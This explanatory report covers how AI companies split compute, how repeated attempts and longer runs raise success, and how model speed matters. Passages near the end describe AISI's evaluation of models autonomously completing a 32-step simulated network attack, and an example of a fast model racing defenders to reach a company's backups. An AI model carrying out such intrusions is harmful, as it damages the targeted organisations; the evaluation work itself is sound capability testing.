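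Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) to train a model and 100 to run it. If using ten times as much computation for training cuts the computation needed to run the model to a tenth, the company uses 10 zettaFLOP on each, or 20 in total instead of 101, and users notice no difference.

The exchange need not be one for one. If multiplying training by 10 to the power β lets the company divide inference by 10 to the power α, total compute is lowest when α × *I* = β × *T*, because at that point a small shift in either direction saves nothing. For example, if a tenfold increase in training cuts inference a hundredfold, a company with 300 zettaFLOP should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. The best plan would put ten times as much compute into one as the other only if α and β differed by a factor of ten. The evidence that Villalobos and Atkinson collected doesn't support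 a ratio that extreme.

Early figures for OpenAI fitted this surprisingly well. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at that time trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token took three times as much computing power as generating one, so training a model took as much as generating about 30 trillion tokens. More recently, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reported that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024.

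A company in that position could therefore roughly double its number of copies by stopping all research and training on the day it finished a model. That is a large increase, but far smaller than going from one copy to a million. The balance between research and serving users could shift if companies exhaust the known ways of saving on inference, or if they misjudge demand. The increase would be much larger for a company that kept its models secret and had few users, because nearly all its chips would have been used for research.

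### What the end of a training run frees

Research continues after a company finishes a model. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on R&D computing with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which roughly $500 million, or 10%, went to final runs. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

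These figures are shares of spending. Final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so their share of computing operations is probably higher. Still, if R&D uses half of a company's computing power and final runs use a tenth of that, final runs use only about a twentieth of the total, averaged over the year. A run that lasts three months uses a larger share while it is under way, so finishing it frees more than that average.

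The token formula supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was generating 19 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train GPT-5, but if it was 15 trillion tokens, the computing used to train on that text could generate less than two and a half days of the model's output at that rate. If that training took 100 days, the chips it freed would have added about 2% to daily output.

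Finishing a model can still produce a large workforce suddenly without freeing any chips, because the machines already serving customers can load the new weights in place of the old ones. If the old model always failed at some job and the new one usually succeeds, a company could go from no AI workers on that job to several million as fast as it can switch its machines over. These chips are waiting hardware in the older sense, even though they were already in use. The change is more sudden when the new model adds more abilities at once. A series of models that each learn a few more tasks would bring in the same workforce gradually.

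### Demand for the chips that exist

Idle chips would make a jump in the workforce much larger, but in 2026 the evidence pointed to a shortage. Epoch AI found in May that the number of tokens Google processed was growing about tenfold a year, and the newsletter Exponential View reported about the same growth for all providers combined. The capacity to serve a fixed model was growing only 3.4-fold a year. Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% that year.

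The researchers also estimated how many output tokens programmers might use. There are about 30 million software engineers, and just under half of those in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If all the daily users consumed tokens at rates seen at Meta and Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With very long prompts, the Blackwell racks of late 2025 could supply about 500 million a second.

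The comparison of growth rates is weaker than it looks because token counts don't show how large the models were, and growth in tokens from small models adds little to the demand for computing power. All providers together processed around 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI thinks the same racks could have handled that load with a trillion-weight model if the prompts were short or medium-length. The shortage is most plausible for agents with long contexts.

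Growth in the supply of chips may also be slowing. Juniewicz and You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow no faster than that.

Some people who worried about AI once wanted this kind of shortage. They hoped that if developers advanced as fast as possible, the best systems would always need a large share of the world's hardware, so no single discovery could release thousands of them at once. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument. A system that used much of the world's computing power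 might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon make it possible to run thousands of faster systems. There is a lot of room for such gains, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. Altman used the argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, but then set out to build far more hardware.

The objection about algorithms holds regardless of the other arguments. A shortage shows only that chips are in use with today's methods, and a better algorithm could replace those methods.

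### Who uses the world's AI chips

The largest source of additional computing power for any one developer is the chips that others are using. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for the five leading American developers are as of the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
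| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but data centres had not installed them all. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the installed computing power, and the five developers combined probably used less than half. The rest ran smaller companies' language models, open models, image generators, scientific software and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media.

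If half of OpenAI's chips were serving users, they amounted to about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Switching its research chips to serving users too would have doubled the number of copies. Taking over all 16 million running chips would have multiplied that number by about eighteen.

### How fast chips could change hands

A company can most quickly reassign the chips it already controls, because it only needs to load the model and set up the software that serves it. To use other chips, it needs the owner's agreement. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

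Large transfers of computing power do happen. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone had about a quarter as much capacity as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. New hardware takes longer, because someone has to make and install it. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and later that year it said it had cut this to weeks.

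A developer with a sufficiently useful model could speed up these transfers by outbidding other users. Karnofsky expects the first human-level copies to earn money that pays for hardware to run more copies, which could bring the total into the billions. But customers would need time to find work for so many copies, and long contracts tie up much of the rented capacity. Google and Meta would also have to decide that running someone else's model was worth more than running their own products.

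Without such a model, the shift takes years. Epoch AI imagines two leading developers that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their capacity could grow little faster than the world's supply of chips. To keep quadrupling, they would need worldwide investment in AI hardware, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

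## Can repeated attempts and longer thinking solve problems that one run cannot?

An operator with spare chips can also use them all on one problem, by letting the model attempt it many times or think about it for much longer. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its runs, the chance that a hundred runs all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 459 runs, it is about 99%.

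For a chance of success *p* per attempt and *k* independent attempts, the formula is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a small probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs about 4.6 ÷ *p* attempts for a 99% chance of solving it at least once. A problem that it solves once in a million attempts therefore needs about 4.6 million. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems in a set that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

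### When more attempts stop helping

The formula is useful only if *p* is above zero. It nearly always is, because a language model usually gives some tiny probability to every possible string of tokens, including a correct proof, but *p* can be too small for repeated attempts to help. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write one particular 1,000-token proof about once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts, while the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could write roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens in a year. A claim that a model can solve a problem "with enough attempts" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies how many attempts are allowed.

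Copies of a model also share its blind spots. Suppose that, as far as an operator can tell, a problem is equally likely to be one the model solves in 2% of runs or one it never solves. The average chance of success per attempt is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 43%, instead of the 63% it would be if each attempt had an independent 1% chance. More attempts can't raise it above 50%, though a different prompt, tool or model might.

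### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage by having models attempt each maths or programming problem 10,000 times and each software repair 250 times.

Coverage for a smaller number of attempts was calculated as the chance that a random selection of that many attempts would include a correct one. For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 64 of the 120 possible groups of three include at least one correct attempt, so coverage for three attempts (pass@3) is 53%.

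| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repairing real software (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% after 250 |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% after 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, maths word problems (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% after 10,000 |
| Eight Pythia models, programming contests (CodeContests) | 0% | 0% after 10,000 |

The model needed 250 attempts to solve 56% of the software repairs. If every repair had the same 15.9% chance of success per attempt, 30 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so the chances must vary widely from one problem to the next. That variation can explain why coverage often grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and the next hundred solve those with a chance of around 1%. If the chances are spread evenly over powers of ten, each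 tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same share of solved problems.

Brown and colleagues fitted coverage with the formula exp(*a* × *k*ᵇ), where *k* is the number of attempts. The formula fitted most models well, but it fitted one of them poorly on formal proofs. Fitting it to the two SWE-bench figures gives *a* = −1.84 and *b* = −0.21. On that curve, coverage would reach about 70% after 2,500 attempts, so ten times the computing power would add 14 percentage points.

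Repetition can still be good value. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the repairs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 26.7% for $51. Repeated attempts can also make up for less training, to an extent that depends on how easily answers can be checked. According to a table that Epoch AI reproduces, they can make up for as much as a thousandfold cut in training when checking is easy, but this takes a millionfold increase in inference. When checking is difficult, they can make up for at most a tenfold cut, which takes about 28 times the inference.

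### Finding the correct answer

In the same experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the MATH problems after 100 attempts and to 98.4% after 10,000. But someone using the model would not know which answer was correct. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, and also using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. With these methods, the extra 9,900 attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%. Part of the gap between 41.4% and 98.4% is probably luck, since an attempt counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was wrong.

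Voting stops improving because it picks the answer the model gives most often. If 30% of attempts give the right number and 40% give the same wrong one, a vote among ten attempts might pick the right number by chance, but a vote among ten thousand almost never will. Small votes do help when the right answer is already the most common one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports that a vote among five attempts raised accuracy from 67.0% to 74.7%, averaged over 14 pairings of a model and a test, while having the copies debate gave 71.5%.

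A verifier that makes occasional mistakes can also undo the benefit. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and its verifier accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. For every correct answer that passes, about ten wrong ones pass too. More attempts produce more of both in the same proportion.

Proof checkers come closest to a perfect verifier. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step is valid under its rules. It also lets a model check parts of a proof separately, which makes retrying much more effective. If a proof has 32 parts and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole proof right in 3% of attempts. If it can check each part and retry any wrong ones once, the chance rises to 72%.

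Someone still has to check that the Lean code states the intended theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, that OpenAI released in September 2026. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

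### Thinking for longer

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first widely available "reasoning model". OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and found that its accuracy rose with more thinking time. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American mathematics exam with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Repeated attempts can add to the gains from longer thinking. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 attempts with a trained scorer raised it to 93%.

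Agents can use far more tokens, because they can run programs, see what went wrong and try something else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this by running up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). When an agent's record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the agent could continue.

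Most of the tests showed large gains. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved software engineering performance by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

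The gains are roughly logarithmic here too. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks. Around 8% of the tasks were solvable only with a budget between 10 and 50 million tokens. Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. But results from METR suggest this pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

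A larger token budget mainly lets models complete longer tasks. AISI estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks, measured in human working time, that the best recent models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about two hours to about 14 hours.

Beyond some point, extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already failed. AISI and the security company Irregular measured this using cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high for very short runs because almost none succeed. It falls as runs get longer, then rises again once most of the remaining runs have made a fatal mistake or are following a hopeless approach.

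### One long run or several shorter ones

An operator can extend a run or abandon it and start another. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) compares these two approaches on 14 open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes into a small space or making a program run faster on a chip. The researchers gave four coding agents 100 million tokens per session. Every submission received a score, so the researchers could track each agent's best solution as it spent more tokens.

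They converted the scores to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one that the first side wins. Every tenfold increase in independent attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the task.

Several agents gained rating faster than this at first, but over all the tasks combined, every agent was gaining more slowly by the largest budgets, so starting a new run would have helped more than continuing. On one packing task, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single long session by 264 rating points, which means winning about 82% of comparisons. It beat ten short sessions by 355 points, or about 89% of comparisons.

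In the programming contests studied, the agents levelled off within a day, while expert human contestants kept improving for days and the strongest overtook the agents. The agents' solutions evidently still had room for improvement. Liu and colleagues attribute this plateau to the agents' limited ability to learn from their own earlier work, which a better model or better memory software might change.

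The best split also depends on the kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where an agent gradually changes the state of a computer. An agent that restarts such a task loses its earlier progress.

### Does reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

Reinforcement learning may only make successful attempts more likely, in which case the model as it was before that training would solve the same problems given enough attempts. A good reason to suspect this is that training can't reward a solution the model never produces. But a model might learn separate steps from easier problems and combine them to solve a harder one.

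Experiments from 2025 support both views. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when both had many. *ProRL*, from Nvidia, reported that longer training on a wider range of tasks produced a model that could solve some problems the original model never solved, however many attempts the original had.

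For an operator, the difference may matter less than the size of the increase. Raising *p* from one in a million to one in ten cuts the expected number of attempts from a million to ten. The original model could also solve such a problem, but usually only if someone paid for an enormous number of attempts.

### The unsolved Erdős problems

Unsolved mathematics is a good test of new ability, because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five models did on them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean without internet access.

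A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved at least one more problem by going over budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their software had charged Astra at a cheaper model's prices, which let it spend more than $500 on an attempt. It disproved the conjecture in problem 1, which dates from 1931, but they didn't count the result because the true cost was $405.

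Epoch AI also ran Astra again with larger budgets and different setups. Counting every attempt, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so it did not need retries to solve them. The retries did produce some variety. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74. Retrying did matter for solving problems 548 and 571. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-three chance of success, an operator who stops after one attempt will miss the solution two times out of three.

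Epoch AI made two to five attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, for a total of 172. A few failures are weak evidence about any single conjecture, because a problem that Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving on each attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts 30% of the time. The 172 failures together are stronger evidence, because if Astra had a 2% chance per attempt on all 56 conjectures, there would be only a 3% chance of it failing every time. A 1% chance per attempt is still quite possible, and 459 attempts at each conjecture would then solve nearly all of them. At the roughly $1,100 per attempt that Epoch AI's spending implies, this would cost about $500,000 per conjecture.

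All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. The main test cost about $10,000 per solution at its $300 limit. The extra spending therefore found more solutions, but each cost more, as expected once the easier problems had been solved. However, the experiment was not designed to measure this, and the total includes the cost of solving some problems that Astra had already solved.

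These figures are for solutions written in Lean, and writing a solution in Lean can take far more work than the mathematics itself. In an earlier case, an OpenAI model's proof about an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model may therefore find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before the translation into Lean is finished.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. AI companies have generally disclosed little about how many attempts such results took, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from better models and how much from greater spending.

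An earlier Google DeepMind project suggests that repeated attempts can sometimes replace a more elaborate search. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the company's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 Erdős problems using several agents directed by an elaborate search procedure. A simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, later solved the same nine, but at greater cost on the hardest ones. The researchers tested it only on those nine, so it is unclear how it would have done on the full set.

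### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack by itself. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

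A 30% success rate is more useful to an attacker than to an employer, because an attacker needs only one success and can easily tell when an attempt has worked. If attempts are independent, three give a 66% chance of at least one success and ten give 97%. However, the 30% estimate comes from only ten trials, so it is imprecise. If the true rate were 7%, about the lowest reasonably consistent with the result, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

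Retrying is less likely to work on real networks than in the simulation. AISI's network had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and each attempt started on a fresh copy. A company that notices a failed attack can fix the weakness it exploited, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. An attacker could try many companies instead, but a defence shared by all of them might stop every attempt. The formula therefore applies best to networks that nobody monitors, and AISI likewise limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

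The length of each attempt mattered as much as the number of attempts. AISI found that no model could complete the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven earlier models and found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 to 100 million tokens. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

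A better model reduced the number of attempts needed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview later completed the range in six of ten attempts. McFadyen and colleagues note that this was a newer version of the model. At that rate, three attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. The newer version also completed a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the April version had not completed, in three of ten attempts.

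### New abilities and costlier routes to old ones

Repeated attempts multiply the chance of success by at most the number of attempts. A thousand runs turn a one-in-a-thousand chance into 63%, but they turn a one-in-a-billion chance into one in a million at best, which leaves the problem out of reach. Adding copies therefore makes a problem solvable only if the model was already fairly close and someone can recognise the solution.

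A longer run can solve a problem that any number of shorter runs would fail to solve, even with the same model weights. On AISI's evidence, a run on The Last Ones that stops at 10 million tokens always fails, so a thousand such runs would fail too. A single run of 100 million tokens has a real chance of succeeding, and it uses a hundredth as much computing power as those thousand runs.

Whether repeated attempts give users a new ability also depends on what they could do before. In 2024, the DeepSeek model completed more software repairs with 250 attempts at each than any system had managed with one. This was a new ability for anyone who had tests to check the repairs. Once a better model could do the same repairs in one attempt, making 250 attempts was just more expensive. A solution to problem 548 was new to everyone, but Astra needed only three attempts to find it, so the training that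 gave it a reasonable chance of success contributed more than the repeated attempts.

The four models that solved no Erdős problems had only one attempt at each, and may have been able to solve some with more. After GPT-5.4 Pro became the first AI model to solve a problem in another of Epoch AI's collections, *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4 could also solve it at least some of the time. A model can therefore have an ability for months before anyone pays for enough attempts to discover it.

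## What does running faster add that running more copies cannot?

If a problem takes a million tokens of reasoning and one copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second, the answer takes about five and a half hours. A thousand more copies could work on other problems or make separate attempts at this one, but they could not shorten the original chain of reasoning, because each token depends on the ones before it. A copy that writes ten times as fast would finish in about 33 minutes.

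### Work that has to be done in order

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Several people can fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so they have to wait until someone has worked out the earlier ones. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but only the stack can be finished faster by adding processors.

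The formal definition of an inherently serial problem uses circuits. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. For a million inputs, that might mean 400 steps in a row instead of a million. All other problems are inherently serial. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial. Predicting the paths of many colliding balls is a likely example, since each collision changes the next.

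Running more copies can sometimes remove the wait for an earlier step, but it takes a very large number of them. Suppose a calculation has two one-hour stages, and the first has a million possible results. A million copies could each assume a different result and start the second stage immediately, which would cut the total time from two hours to one. Each further yes-or-no detail in the first result would double the number of copies needed.

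A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before writing the next token. Writing out its reasoning lets it build on earlier steps and take more of them. How fast a model can do serial work therefore depends largely on how fast a single copy writes.

The theory applies less to everyday tasks, because it concerns the hardest cases of each problem. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most of the cases people meet in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. Their claim that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial is also only a hypothesis.

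### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Most real jobs mix serial and parallel work. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the serial part limits how much extra processors can help. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies his law to AI agents. If workers can divide up a fraction *f* of a job and there are *n* of them, the speed-up is:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *n*)

Take a job that would occupy one worker for 100 hours, of which 95 can be divided up, so that *f* is 0.95.

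| Workers | Speed of each worker | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Normal | 9.75 hours | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | Normal | 5.1 hours | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | Normal | 5.01 hours | Just under 20 |
| 1,000 | Ten times normal | 31 minutes | 196 |

Suppose a task takes one normal worker 100 hours, and five of those hours are steps that must be done in order, while the rest can be divided among workers. Adding normal workers can never bring the time below five hours, so the speed-up never exceeds 20. A group of 1,000 workers who are each ten times as fast has the same total capacity as 10,000 normal workers, but finishes in about a tenth of the time.

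John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. Suppose the five serial hours are spent writing a test plan and the other 95 applying it to a computer program. Once the plan is written, a thousand workers can apply it to a thousand programs in 95 hours, for a total of 100 hours. One worker would need 95,005 hours to do the same work, so the speed-up is about 950. This assumes that the plan takes no longer to write for a thousand programs than for one.

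Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A patient with a rare illness wants one diagnosis as soon as possible, while a hospital with a long waiting list wants as many diagnoses as it can get.

### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

An operator has to trade the speed of each copy against the number of copies it runs. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, compare the choice to one between a bus and a Ferrari. Larger batches raise total output, but each user's tokens arrive more slowly. On the rack of Nvidia chips that Epoch AI modelled, adding users beyond about 870 only slows everyone down when prompts are short. With 25,000-token prompts, that limit falls to 130.

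SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72* measures this tradeoff using replayed coding-agent sessions. These are the results for Nvidia's GB300 chips running GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for each chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 16,586 | $0.039 |
| 187 | 8,232 | $0.078 |
| 240 | 4,925 | $0.130 |

Making each copy 1.8 times as fast cuts the chip's total output by 70%, which leaves room for about a sixth as many copies. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the job and the number of chips. For the job with *f* = 0.95, an operator with enough chips for 1,000 slow copies would get a speed-up of 19.6. The same chips could run about 167 faster copies, for a speed-up of 32. With chips for only 20 slow copies, the slower setting gives a speed-up of 10.3, compared with 5.3 for the faster one. The two settings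 give equal speed-ups when there are enough chips for about 100 slow copies, and the faster setting is better above that number.

Smaller batches can raise the speed only up to a limit. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real measurements, it found a delay of about 5 milliseconds per step that did not depend on the number of users. That delay alone would limit a copy to about 200 steps a second, although speculative decoding can produce several tokens in one step.

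Adding chips speeds up a single copy of a model only up to a point. Cerebras (2026), which makes chips for fast inference, explains that when a model is split across several processors, the processors have to synchronise after every layer. Adding processors leaves each one with less arithmetic to do but makes synchronising slower, and eventually the whole model slows down. A company that buys a hundred times as many ordinary chips can therefore run about a hundred times as many copies, but it can't make one copy run a hundred times as fast.

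### Speeds on ordinary and specialised chips

Cerebras gets more speed from a different design. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras keeps it whole and covers half of it with SRAM, a very fast memory, beside the arithmetic circuits. According to Xie and colleagues, its WSE-3 chip can read 21,000 terabytes a second from this memory, compared with 8 for a GB200. But that memory holds only 44 gigabytes, so a trillion-weight model like Kimi K2.6 needs at least a dozen wafers. SRAM also costs much more per bit, and the design produces fewer tokens in total for the same money or electricity.

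In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras says the weights and numerical precision are the same as on ordinary chips, so speed is nearly the only difference. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, nearly seven times the speed of cloud services that use ordinary chips.

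*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens a second. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers some Claude models at up to 2.5 times their standard speed, with no change in ability. The increase may be smaller in practice. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues found that the fast version of Opus 4.6 had slowed from over 100 tokens a second to about 70.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed | Time to write 100,000 tokens |
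|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 40 | 5 | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 6 | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | 70 | 8 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 90 | 2.2 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 118 | 1.7 minutes |

The third column uses Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute for human thought, or about 8.3 tokens a second. It shows how fast the copies write, which can be very different from how fast they work. GPT-5 used up to about a million tokens for an hour of human work on METR's tasks. A copy that writes 53 tokens a second takes more than five hours to write a million, so it is slower than the person. At 750 tokens a second, it takes 22 minutes.

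### The forecast in AI 2027

Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second by his conversion. His detailed table lists 430 tokens a second, which is only about 330 words, though it is also about 50 times human speed by Epoch AI's figure.

Dean worked out two extremes for a thousand of the specialised chips he expected the company to have. At one extreme, the chips would run 440,000 copies, the most that fit in their memory, at 45 tokens a second each. At the other, with ten chips to each instance of the model and ten users per instance, they would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall by a factor of 15. Dean guessed that the company would value speed and the number of copies about equally, and chose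 a point in between.

The forecast also assumes that the company has 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power and has designed its own inference chip with memory bandwidth equal to 200 H100s. Its best models are assumed to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during the year while becoming far more capable. Dean attributes that improvement to AI systems doing the research, so the forecast depends on automated research having already gone extremely well. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note that 2027 had been its team's single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

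Speed has turned out to be the easier part. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded Dean's 430 tokens a second in August 2026, but it was not superintelligent, and OpenAI could offer only limited capacity at that speed.

### Rivals who react

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human brain, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Such a mind would have its clearest advantage against a rival who is also trying to act first.

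Suppose an attacker has to take 40 steps in sequence to get from one infected computer to a company's backups, and a model writes 1,000 tokens at each step. The writing takes nearly 13 minutes at 53 tokens a second, but 53 seconds at 750 tokens a second. A defender who isolates the infected computer after five minutes stops the slow attack but not the fast one. More copies of the slow attacker could target other companies at the same time, but each would still need nearly 13 minutes. Likewise, a defender can watch more computers by running more copies, but needs a faster model to investigate a single alarm more quickly.

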